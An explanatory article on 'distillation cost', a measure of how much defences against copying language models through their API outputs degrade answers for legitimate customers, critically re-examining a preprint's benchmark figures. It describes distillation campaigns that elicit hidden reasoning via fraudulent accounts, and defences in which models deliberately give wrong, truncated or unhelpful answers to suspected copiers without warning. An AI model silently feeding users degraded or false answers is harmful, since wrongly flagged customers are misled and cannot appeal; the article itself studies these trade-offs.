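# Distillation cost: measuring how much a defence against model copying harms legitimate users

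## Why defences against distillation also affect ordinary users

Distillation cost (DC) measures how much worse a language model performs for its users after its provider alters its answers to make them less useful for copying. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A rival can collect a model's replies and train another model on them. Providers can respond by, for instance, rewording the replies or hiding part of them, but paying customers then receive the changed replies too. DC expresses their loss as a fraction of the model's original score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions).

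### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier first collects prompts. For *DistillGuard*, the preprint that introduced DC, Jiang (2026) assembled 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as summaries and creative writing. The copier sends each prompt to the teacher through its API, the interface by which other programs use the model, and stores the answer with the prompt. The copier then fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case the stored prompts and answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, its internal numbers, until it gives a higher probability to the words that the teacher wrote. If the training works, the student also does better on prompts that were not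 in the training examples.

The copier never has access to the teacher's weights. For this reason, Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation cannot steal an entire model, though it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. Distillation is still cheap. Jiang estimates that a small copying job of a few thousand queries costs tens of dollars, and cites Stanford's Alpaca project, which fine-tuned a small open model on 52,000 question-and-answer pairs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

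Reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its final answer, are the most useful output to a copier because they give the student model a method to imitate as well as an answer. When providers stopped showing these traces in full, copiers tried other ways to get them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

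Distillation is not improper in itself. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research, mostly without complaint from the providers. The defences target people who train a copy without the provider's permission, not legitimate users, who use the teacher's answers for their own work.

### What providers have told their customers

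Three large American providers described distillation as a current threat within two weeks in February 2026. In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and reported new methods of evading its safeguards (Taipei Times, 2026). On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. On 23 February Anthropic reported the largest figures, over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

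The companies make different commitments to ordinary users. Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". This amounts to promising a DC near zero, though Anthropic gave no figure and named no test. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentioned defences that "can degrade student model performance" but did not comment on how they affect customers' answers. It said that average users face little risk from the attacks, but gave no such assurance about the defences. The passages of OpenAI's memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) acknowledge "legitimate use cases for distillation" and forbid imitation of its frontier models. They set rules for how customers may use the answers but don't address the quality of those answers.

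In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign, with 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts, as Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reported. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) was citing early evidence that new methods had cut the data reaching distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. Both figures come from Anthropic. If the rate counts requests, a million legitimate ones would set off fewer than a thousand false alarms. The rate does not measure the quality of the answers received by customers whose requests are not flagged.

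### Ways of spoiling an answer for copying

Some defences leave the answers unchanged. A provider can limit how many queries an account sends, ban the account, or mark the text statistically to recognise a copy later. DC concerns output-level defences, which change the answer itself, and Jiang sorts these into three kinds. If a customer asks how long a train needs to cover 240 km at 80 km/h, the unaltered answer shows the distance divided by the speed and gives the result, 3 hours.

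- **Rewording (Jiang's "perturbation").** A second model rewrites the answer before the customer sees it: three hours, since the train covers 80 km in each. The hope is that a student learns less from text that no longer has the teacher's own wording. In Jiang's version the strength runs from 0, where the second model should leave the text as it is, to 1, where it may reorganise everything as long as the content stays correct.
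- **Inserting wrong answers ("poisoning").** The customer gets a tidy calculation that ends in 4 hours. Jiang had the teacher itself write these, with instructions to solve the problem but reach a wrong result, so that they would match its usual style. They replaced the true answers to 5, 15 or 30% of prompts, chosen at random.
- **Withholding content ("throttling").** The customer gets "3 hours" and no working. A cruder form cuts every answer off at a fixed length. Jiang set the limit at 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the teacher could otherwise write up to 4,096.

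Other defences act while the teacher is generating text. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would harm a student's training, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them. Product of Experts (PoE) blends the teacher's next-token probabilities with those of a small stand-in student.

Papers use these terms differently. In *DistillGuard*, ADS stands for "adversarial decoding strategies", a broader group that Jiang left for later work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses "output perturbation" for the whole family, including antidistillation sampling, whereas Jiang uses "perturbation" only for rewording.

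Some of these measures are already in commercial use. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4, which is a mild form of withholding. They also cite a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which revealed a different kind of measure, in which Anthropic's API silently adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions.

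### Why the customer gets the altered answer

If a provider knew which queries came from copiers, it could spoil only those answers. Jiang argues that it cannot know, because a distillation query looks the same as a legitimate one when it arrives at the API. This is hard to dispute for a single query. For example, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that copiers had sent, and any consultancy might send the same request, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning.

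The claim is too strong when applied to a whole campaign. Anthropic identified the copiers from the pattern of their traffic, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. Shared payment methods and matching timing gave further evidence. But the provider keeps answering the copiers' requests while the pattern forms. Copiers also try to disguise this pattern. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic's February totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a small company's software could easily produce.

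Some warning signs of distillation also appear in legitimate work. OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. A firm testing its own customer-service bot may well score responses and generate large amounts of synthetic data. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity by mistake and so interfere with normal commercial use.

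A provider using an output-level defence can therefore either alter every answer, which harms every customer, or alter answers only for accounts it suspects, which harms the customers it suspects wrongly. Techzine reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 works in the second way, hiding how it reaches its answers and giving deliberately unhelpful responses when it encounters an apparent distillation attempt. DC measures the loss to someone who receives altered answers. To know the total harm, a provider also needs to know how many legitimate users receive them.

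Better detection would not fully solve the problem, because customers and copiers largely want the same thing from an answer. Distillation reproduces the link between a question and a good reply, and Jiang points out that customers are paying for that link. In the train example, the working helps a pupil check the result and helps a student model learn to divide distance by speed, so removing it would harm both.

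This argument holds only to the extent that customers and copiers want the same things from an answer. If a defence hides the working, a customer who needs only the figure of 3 hours loses nothing, but a copier loses the most valuable part. ADS relies on a bolder assumption, that some wordings are acceptable to a human reader but train a student model badly. Libon and colleagues object that ADS lowers the quality of answers to all queries, so a customer who needs a correct answer will sometimes have to ask again.

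### Distillation cost and distillation effectiveness

To find the DC of a defence, a tester runs the same teacher on a benchmark twice, once with the defence off (the undefended teacher) and once with it on (the defended teacher). DC is the drop in score divided by the undefended teacher's score. If a teacher answers 80% of the questions correctly without the defence and 72% with it, the score drops by 8 percentage points, so DC is 8/80, or 0.10. A DC of 0 means that the score did not fall. As DC approaches 1, the defended teacher becomes useless for that kind of task.

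Its companion measure, distillation effectiveness (DE), shows how well copying still works under the defence. The tester trains two students in the same way, one on undefended answers and one on defended answers, and divides the second student's score by the first's. If the student trained on undefended answers scores 60% and the other scores 45%, DE is 0.75, which means the copier keeps three quarters of the performance it would have got from an undefended teacher.

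Distillation cost is the loss of quality that legitimate users experience because of a defence. Both names for it can be misread. "Distillation cost", for example, sounds like the price of distilling a model, such as the tens of dollars that a copier spends on queries. The measure doesn't include that price, the computing power that a defence uses, or the "significant revenue" that, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic has turned away by refusing suspicious traffic.

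"Distillation effectiveness" (DE) measures how well the copying works, not how well the defence works, so a low DE is good for the defender. A DE of 0.98 means that the student has kept 98% of its score and the defence has achieved almost nothing, which was the usual outcome in Jiang's own tests. The provider wants both DE and DC to be low, since DC measures how much the teacher has lost and DE measures how much the student has kept.

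The concern behind DC predates the term. When Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed ADS in *Antidistillation Sampling*, they set two conditions. Students trained on the altered text should do worse than students trained on the teacher's ordinary text, and the altered text should remain probable under the teacher's ordinary word probabilities, which they called "nominal utility". Probable text can still be wrong, since one wrong digit can ruin a solution in which every other word is likely. Savani and colleagues therefore measured the teacher's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and plotted it against the student's. The strength of the defence is adjustable, and increasing it lowers the teacher's accuracy as well as the student's.

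Such a plot shows the loss but doesn't give a single number that can be used across defences and tests. Jiang introduced one in March 2026, named it distillation cost (DC), and gave a formula for it. Because DC is a proportion, it expresses drops on a test scored in per cent and a test scored from 1 to 10 in the same unit.

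## Computing distillation cost step by step

Jiang defines DC for one benchmark at a time. If S_b is the score on benchmark b, then:

DC_b = 1 − S_b(defended teacher) / S_b(undefended teacher)

The denominator is the reference score. With several benchmarks, the tester computes DC for each one and averages the results. Every benchmark gets the same weight, whether it has 80 questions or 500.

DC takes much less compute to measure than DE because the calculation doesn't involve a student model. The three benchmarks in *DistillGuard* have 744 questions in total, whereas each measurement of DE required a student trained on 10,000 answers.

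### The procedure

1. Choose the model version, the prompts and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token and how long an answer may be. Record all of them.
2. Run the undefended teacher on every benchmark question and store the answers.
3. If the defence works on finished text, apply it to the stored answers. If it acts while the teacher is writing, run the teacher again with the defence on.
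4. Score both sets of answers with the same scorer, which may be an answer-checking program, a set of software tests or a judge.
5. Divide the defended score by the undefended score and subtract the result from 1.
6. Report the DC for each benchmark, then the average.

The settings in step 1 matter because changing them can lower a score as much as a defence does. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the token it rates as most probable, and higher values give other tokens a better chance. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model in Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 19.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at 0.6. A tester who accidentally used 1.0 for the undefended run and 0.6 for the defended run would get a DC of 0.60 even if the defence had no effect. This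 is an extreme case, since the model is prone to loops when it reasons, and at least 80% of its answers hit the length limit in both runs.

The tester also has to set the thinking mode, because many models can either write a long reasoning trace before answering or answer directly, and the defaults differ even within one family. Qwen3 models use thinking mode by default, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), whereas the standard prompt template of Qwen3.5-0.8B turns it off. The choice affects the reference score. For example, Qwen3-14B gets 96.8% on MATH-500 with thinking and 90.0% without.

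### Why the tester stores the answers

Suppose the teacher's stored answer to the train question from the previous section is 3 hours, and the reworded version ends with 4 hours. The rewording must have introduced the mistake. If the tester had asked the teacher again before rewording, the teacher might have made the mistake itself. When both scores are based on the same stored answers, only the defence can make the scores differ.

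Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so this setting does not fully replace storing the answers. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software for running models chooses this order partly based on the batch, the group of requests that the hardware processes together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer then continues from that different token.

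*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, running it alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. The answer from the batch of 8 diverged from the solo run at the 58th token, while the other batches matched it. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy on whole benchmarks at temperature 0 and found that it varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, made the results much more stable.

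Jiang generated the teacher's answers to the 10,000 training prompts once and reused them for every defence. The paper doesn't state whether the benchmark answers used to compute the DC figures also came from a stored set.

Some defences that work on finished text still need new output from the teacher. Each of Jiang's deliberately wrong answers, for example, took a second request. DC also depends on which prompts are randomly selected. In a benchmark of 80 questions, a 5% rate affects only four, and DC will differ according to whether the teacher had answered those four well. A careful tester saves the selection and repeats the measurement with several other selections.

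Stored answers also cause a problem when a benchmark includes follow-up questions, because the teacher's second answer depends on its first, and a real customer's conversation would contain the altered first answer. If the tester stores a whole undefended conversation and alters it afterwards, DC will not include any mistakes that would have carried over from one answer to the next. It is better to generate each later answer with the altered earlier ones in place.

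### Defences that act while the teacher is writing

Antidistillation sampling and Product of Experts change how each token is chosen, rather than editing a finished answer. So does the defence that Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) propose in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. They record the teacher's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for answers in its normal style and in an unusual one. They then add the average difference between the two to the activations as the teacher writes, which pushes it towards the unusual style. One of their styles makes the teacher follow a wrong line of reasoning before correcting itself, and another fills the answer with technical jargon.

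To find the DC of such a defence, the tester has to run the teacher again with the defence on, and its answers will differ from the undefended ones partly by chance. At a temperature above 0, the tester should repeat both runs with several seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices) and compare the averages. Suppose three undefended runs score 78, 80 and 82%, and three defended runs score 74, 76 and 78%. The averages are 80% and 76%, so DC is 0.05. A tester who ran each version only once could have got anything from 0 (78% against 78%) to 0.10 (74% against 82%).

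Results can also vary by chance because Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence picks a style at random for each request, using details such as the user's ID and the time. Two customers who send the same prompt can get answers in different styles, and one style may reduce accuracy more than another. A single run tests each question in only one style, so to cover the others, the tester can repeat the run with different request details or measure DC separately for each style.

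The defence alters answers only for users whom a separate detector flags as malicious, so a tester should measure distillation cost (DC) with the defence forced on.

### The set-up in DistillGuard

Jiang used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to stand in for a commercial teacher. The model ran in non-thinking mode at temperature 0, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. In this mode, it still writes out the steps of a mathematics problem, but as part of the answer instead of in a separate trace beforehand.

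The three benchmarks test different kinds of work:

- **MATH-500** has 500 competition problems in seven areas of mathematics. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The undefended teacher scored 78.4%, or 392 problems.
- **HumanEval+** has 164 programming problems. Each gives the name and inputs of a Python function with a description of what it should do, and the model writes the function. A program then runs the function on a set of test cases, which is larger than in the original HumanEval so that fewer faulty solutions pass. The undefended teacher scored 98.8%, or 162 problems. Testers should record the version of the benchmark; the leaderboard of EvalPlus, the project behind it, uses version 0.1.10 and counts a problem as solved only if the first attempt passes.
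- **MT-Bench** has 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, reasoning and the humanities. Another language model acts as the judge and scores the answers from 1 to 10. Jiang used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, and the undefended teacher scored 8.44.

Jiang tested nine configurations, three of each kind of defence. For rewording, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was instructed to change only minor wording at strength 0.3, change the sentence structure and vocabulary at 0.7, and rewrite the answer completely in its own words at 1.0. Truncation could cut an answer off mid-sentence.

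| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, strength 0.3 | about 0 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Rewording, strength 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Rewording, strength 1.0 | 0.079 | 0.117 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| Wrong answers, 5% | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Wrong answers, 15% | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Wrong answers, 30% | 0.235 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.098 |
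| Removal of the reasoning | 0.839 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 0.311 |
| Truncation at 512 tokens | 0.130 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| Truncation at 1,024 tokens | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Removing the reasoning has by far the highest distillation cost, as it cut the teacher's MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Rewording mostly harmed code. Jiang attributes this to the rewriting model, which renamed variables, rearranged the logic or broke the handling of unusual inputs despite instructions to keep the answer correct.

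### Two rows worked by hand

When 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the teacher's MATH-500 score fell from 392 correct problems to 300. DC on MATH-500 is therefore 1 − 300/392, or 0.235. On HumanEval+ the score fell from 162 problems to 160, which gives 1 − 160/162, or 0.012. The MT-Bench value of 0.046 corresponds to a fall from 8.44 to about 8.05. The average across the three benchmarks is (0.235 + 0.012 + 0.046)/3 = 0.098, as in the table.

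Truncation at 1,024 tokens reduced the number of MATH-500 problems the teacher solved from 392 to 376, so DC is 1 − 376/392, or 0.041. It didn't change the HumanEval+ score, presumably because the programs were short enough to fit, and it lowered the MT-Bench score by only about 0.02 points. The average DC across the three benchmarks is (0.041 + 0.000 + 0.002)/3 = 0.014.

The arithmetic is right in both rows, but the HumanEval+ value in the first row is suspiciously low. At a rate of 30%, about 49 of the 164 programs should have been deliberately wrong, yet the teacher solved only two fewer problems. Jiang suggests that the test cases catch the corrupted solutions, and that code written to be wrong often still passes. The first explanation can't be right, because a program that fails its tests lowers the defended score and so raises DC. If the second is right, either the teacher mostly failed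 to write faulty programs when told to, or the tests were too weak to find the faults. A provider could then learn very little from the value of 0.012 about customers who receive code that really is wrong. The instruction worked much better on MATH-500, where DC was roughly 0.8 times the share of wrong answers at all three rates.

### Negative values

DC is negative when the defended teacher scores higher than the undefended one. The MATH-500 value shown as "about 0" in the first row of the table is almost certainly negative. If it were exactly 0, the row's average would be 0.031, but Jiang gives 0.030. The published average fits if the lightly reworded answers got 393 problems right instead of 392, which makes DC 1 − 393/392, or about −0.003.

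One extra problem out of 500 is most likely chance. A larger negative value might mean that the defence improves some answers, for example if the rewriting model corrects a mistake. It could also come from a fault in the scoring. If the checking program fails to recognise the teacher's usual format for final answers, a defence that happens to tidy up that format will raise the score without helping customers. A tester can look for these causes by reading the answers whose marks changed.

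Setting negative values to zero would hide this evidence and make the average too high. Suppose a defence has no real effect, and chance alone produces a DC of 0.02 on one benchmark and −0.02 on another. The average is 0, which is correct. If the tester replaces the negative value with 0, the average becomes 0.01 and a harmless defence appears harmful. This error doesn't cancel out over many benchmarks, because chance can then only raise the average.

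### Limits of the published figures

The MATH-500 reference score is lower than the one the model's developers report. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Qwen3-14B 90.0% in non-thinking mode, against Jiang's 78.4%. The gap is similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the undistilled student, which scored 77.6% in the Qwen report and 68.4% in Jiang's test. Since both models scored about an eighth lower in Jiang's test, the cause is probably the test set-up rather than the teacher. The Qwen team ran its Qwen3 models at temperature 0.7 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, eight times Jiang's limit. The prompts or the checking program may also have differed.

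A low reference score doesn't necessarily distort DC. If the set-up removes the same proportion of correct answers from both runs, the ratio of their scores stays the same. This is plausible for the deliberately wrong answers, because they are selected at random, regardless of a problem's difficulty or length. The assumption is less safe for truncation. If Jiang's own limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some long answers in the undefended run, those problems already count as failures, so a stricter limit can't lower the score on them any further. DC would then be too low for a customer whose ordinary service allows longer answers.

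The MT-Bench DC values for rewording (0.000, 0.003 and 0.015) may be too low, because the judge and the rewriting model are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also the undistilled student. Jiang acknowledges that the judge may favour text from its own family, but argues that this bias is the same in every experiment and so doesn't affect comparisons. That argument doesn't hold for rewording, where the judge compares answers in the teacher's words with answers in the words of another copy of itself. If it favours its own style, it will score the reworded answers too high. A judge from a different family would avoid this problem.

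All the figures come from a single teacher. The harm from rewording probably depends on the gap in ability between the teacher and the rewriting model, which here had half as many parameters. A better rewriting model might break fewer programs, and the same model might do more damage to a stronger teacher's answers. Jiang also appears to have run each configuration only once, since the total of 150 GPU-hours matches ten experiments of 15 hours each. The table therefore has no error bars.

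Jiang promised to release the code, data and configuration files on publication. There is no sign so far of a public release, a revised version of the paper or an independent replication. Ngo and Chattopadhyay don't mention *DistillGuard* in their review of earlier defences. Anyone with the same open models could repeat the DC measurements, but would have to guess the benchmark prompts, the software versions and the random selection of wrong answers.

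## Scoring what users actually receive

DC compares two scores, so it only measures damage that the scorer can detect. A program that checks only the final number gives the same mark to a full solution and to a bare "3 hours". It can also fail to find the number and mark a correct answer as wrong. The largest figure in *DistillGuard* is probably wrong because of such a failure, and some of the smallest may be too low because the scorer missed errors.

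### The reasoning-removal anomaly

Jiang concludes that removing the reasoning hurts users as much as it hurts copiers, because the teacher's MATH-500 score falls to 12.6%, a DC of 0.839.

The teacher lost 329 correct answers, although the procedure described in the paper's appendix should hardly have changed its score. The teacher first writes its full answer. A program then searches the text for a marker, such as "the answer is", an equals sign or a box around the result, and keeps only the final number or expression. The MATH-500 scorer checks only that final result, so removing the steps before it should leave a correct answer correct and DC at about 0.

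Jiang doesn't discuss this conflict. The following explanations are inferences from the paper's description:

- **Faulty extraction.** The program may have kept the wrong piece of text. If a solution ends with "x = 2 or x = 5", a program that keeps whatever follows the last equals sign returns only 5.
- **A scoring mismatch.** The extraction program may have removed the box around the result, while the scorer looked for a box and marked most answers without one as wrong.
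- **A teacher made to answer without reasoning.** Jiang may have run the teacher again with an instruction to give only the answer. The teacher would then have had to solve competition problems without writing any steps, and a large loss would be real. But this contradicts the appendix, as well as the paper's statement that all experiments use identical teacher outputs.

The HumanEval+ result suggests that the extraction was at fault at least some of the time. For code, it kept only the body of the function. Deleting comments and explanations can't make a working program fail its tests, but the number of solved problems fell from 162 to 150, so the extraction probably also deleted something the programs needed, such as a helper function or a library import.

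The student's score makes it less likely that the teacher had to answer without reasoning. After training on the stripped answers, the student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, compared with 12.6% for the defended teacher. If 12.6% were the teacher's real ability to answer directly, a model half its size would have beaten it easily. That would be surprising, but it is possible because the student had practised giving short answers and may still have written some steps.

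Anyone with the stored texts could settle the question by comparing the teacher's full answer, the extracted answer and the official answer for each problem whose mark changed. If the full answer is right and the extracted one differs, the extraction caused the error. If all three agree, the scorer caused it. If the teacher's original output contains no reasoning, the teacher had to answer without it. The tester could also give the scorer the 500 official answers with no surrounding text, and any score below 100% would reveal a mismatch.

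If the extraction or the scorer caused the whole drop, the true DC on MATH-500 is about 0. The average DC for reasoning removal then falls from 0.311 to 0.032, almost the same as the average for the lightest rewording. The apparent protection would also be in doubt. Faulty extraction would have put wrong answers into the student's training data, and a scorer that couldn't parse bare answers would have penalised a student trained to give them.

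### Hiding the reasoning after the model has used it

Companies with reasoning models typically withhold the model's reasoning from customers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These models write their reasoning separately from their answer, so the service can remove the reasoning without searching for the answer. Jiang's teacher, by contrast, wrote both in the same text.

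Hiding a separate reasoning trace doesn't affect the final answer, because the model has already done the reasoning. A benchmark that scores only final answers should therefore give a DC of about 0, even though the customer has lost the explanation. If the scorer also graded the explanation, a bare answer would lose most of its marks and DC would be high. Either result could be correct, depending on what the customer wants. A tester should state whether the scorer read only the final answer or everything the customer would see.

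The 0.839 figure comes from a different procedure, probably a faulty one, so it is not evidence about services that hide reasoning in this way.

### When a defence alters only some answers

Some defences leave most answers unchanged. Jiang, for example, replaced 5, 15 or 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones. The published DC then averages altered and unaltered answers, but a short calculation can separate the two.

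Suppose a provider alters a randomly chosen share r of its answers. Let S be the undefended teacher's score and q the average score of the altered answers. The unaltered answers still score S on average, so:

defended score = (1 − r)S + rq

Putting this into the definition of DC gives:

DC = 1 − [(1 − r)S + rq] / S = r(1 − q/S)

The part in brackets, 1 − q/S, is the proportional loss on an altered answer. If every altered answer scores 0, DC equals r, so a provider that alters 30% of its answers can have a DC of at most 0.30 on MATH-500 or HumanEval+. On MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1, the maximum is 0.3 × (1 − 1/8.44), or 0.26.

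The same equation gives the score of the altered answers: q = S(1 − DC/r). For the experiment with 30% wrong answers, the results are:

| Benchmark | Undefended score (S) | DC | Implied score of altered answers (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.4% | 0.235 | about 17% |
| HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 0.012 | about 95% |
| MT-Bench | 8.44 out of 10 | 0.046 | about 7.15 out of 10 |

Only the MATH-500 result is as expected for deliberately wrong answers. The experiments with 5% and 15% wrong answers give similar values of q, about 18% and 12%. A customer who receives one of these altered answers is 78% less likely to get a correct result. The DC of 0.235 is much lower because it includes the 70% of answers that the defence did not alter.

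On HumanEval+, by contrast, about 95% of the programs that were supposed to be wrong passed their tests. The student trained on data with 30% wrong answers scored 93.9% on this benchmark, higher than the 91.5% of the student trained on undefended answers. Jiang suggests that the corrupted examples left a smaller clean dataset, which may have reduced overfitting. A simpler explanation is that most of the "wrong" programs did work, though the students' scores differ by only four problems. The teacher may have written working programs because the prompt said to "ensure the final answer is wrong", and a function has no final answer in the sense that a mathematics problem does.

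The MT-Bench figure is harder to interpret. In writing and roleplay it isn't clear what counts as a wrong answer, so some altered answers may have been good. In mathematics and science the judge may have missed errors, since it had half as many parameters as the teacher and the errors were meant to look convincing. If the altered answers deserved 3 out of 10, DC should have been 0.3 × (1 − 3/8.44), or 0.19, about four times the published figure.

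The formula assumes that the provider chooses at random which answers to alter. If the provider alters only the answers to hard questions, for example, the undefended teacher would have scored below its average on those questions anyway. The tester then needs the undefended score on those questions, S_a, and the formula becomes DC = r(S_a − q)/S.

### Checking whether the scorer notices damage

The reasoning-removal experiment gives more direct evidence that the MT-Bench judge was insensitive. For open-ended questions, the defence kept only the last paragraph of the answer, so a customer who asked for a travel article would have received only its closing lines. Yet the teacher's MT-Bench score fell by only 2%, from 8.44 to about 8.26. The judge therefore rated the teacher's last paragraphs above the complete answers of the undistilled student, which scored 8.04.

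The judge probably rewarded fluent writing and gave little weight to missing content. Some answers may have been only one paragraph long, leaving the defence nothing to remove, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result because the benchmark includes essays and multi-step problems.

A low DC can therefore mean that the defence did no harm, that it failed to change the answers as intended, or that the scorer missed the harm. A tester can check the scorer by deliberately damaging some answers, for example by changing a correct result or deleting every paragraph except the last. If the score barely falls, a low DC from that scorer doesn't show that a defence is harmless. Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison should help it catch factual errors.

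The tester should also score the altered answers separately instead of working out q afterwards. Jiang's largest experiment had about 49 altered programs and 24 altered MT-Bench conversations, few enough for a person to read them all.

### Defences that act only on suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence is meant to spare legitimate users altogether, since it steers the teacher towards an unusual style only when a detector classifies the user as malicious. The detector examines each request and the sender's account details. Besides the false start and technical jargon described earlier, the styles include informal notes ("scratchpad") and a digression on an unrelated subject ("distractor").

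The steering stops after the first 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the style, so that the teacher can return to the problem. Without this limit, a teacher steered towards the distractor style could ramble and never reach an answer. Steering can also make an answer wrong. One test question asked how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Under stronger scratchpad steering, the teacher rounded 50/60 to 0.83 and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

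Ngo and Chattopadhyay used Google's open model Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, three of their four student models lost between 9% and a little over 11% of their accuracy. The strongest student lost 6 to 7% on GSM8K and MATH-500. They report that the teacher's accuracy fell very little. The distractor style harmed students most on GSM8K, and the teacher was also most accurate in that style.

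The listed temperature is 0.7 for the teacher's normal answers and 0.9 for its styled ones. If the accuracy comparison used these settings, it measured the combined effect of the defence and more random word choice.

They also compared the altered answers with those from ADS and DOGe, a defence that fine-tunes the teacher itself to make its answers harder to learn from. The quality scores come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged answers to 50 GSM8K problems on a scale from 1 to 5.

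| Measure | ADS | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with repetition loops | 10.40% | 4.46% | 0.50% |
| Answers with no final result | 19.48% | 4.91% | 1.03% |
| Coherence | 3.40 | 4.48 | 3.72 |
| Helpfulness | 3.46 | 4.16 | 4.12 |

If an answer without a result scores 0, and the questions that got such answers were no harder than the rest, missing results alone would give a DC of roughly 0.19 for ADS and 0.01 for style steering. Wrong results would add to both figures. Ngo and Chattopadhyay ran the rival defences themselves and chose their settings, so ADS and DOGe might do better if their own developers ran them. The quality scores can't be converted into DC because the comparison doesn't include the undefended teacher.

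The judge that scored DOGe's answers may also have missed damage. The answers often start well and then collapse into repetition, yet the judge gave them the highest marks for coherence. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suspect that the judge gave more weight to the fluent opening than to the broken ending.

Accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. A scoring program can accept a correct result in a text that a customer would find unreadable. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used answer-forcing, in which the prompt tells the model to end with a clearly marked final answer. Even with DOGe at a high strength, a student trained on the teacher's unfiltered answers reached 91% accuracy by learning from their intact openings. They concluded that task accuracy "fails to capture" how much less useful the teacher had become.

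### What false alarms cost

Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a suitable detector exists and leave its accuracy to future work. Their claim that ordinary customers receive unmodified answers is true only if the detector never flags a legitimate user. If it flags a share f of legitimate requests, their average cost is:

average DC = f × DC when triggered

This is the formula for partly altered answers, with f in place of r. It assumes that flagged requests are typical of legitimate requests. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a DC of 0.10 when the defence triggers, the average DC is 0.0001, which is far too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

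Customers whom the detector wrongly flags still lose the full 0.10. The detector that Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe labels users, not individual requests, so the same people could receive worse answers every time. If a provider has 100,000 legitimate customers and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, all the harm falls on 100 people. With a harsher defence, such as Jiang's deliberately wrong mathematics answers, each of them would lose 78% of the teacher's accuracy, while the average DC would be only 0.0008.

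These customers would also struggle to find out what had happened. Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer altered answers to refusals or bans because a copier who doesn't notice the defence will keep paying for useless data. A wrongly flagged customer likewise gets no warning and has nothing specific to appeal against.

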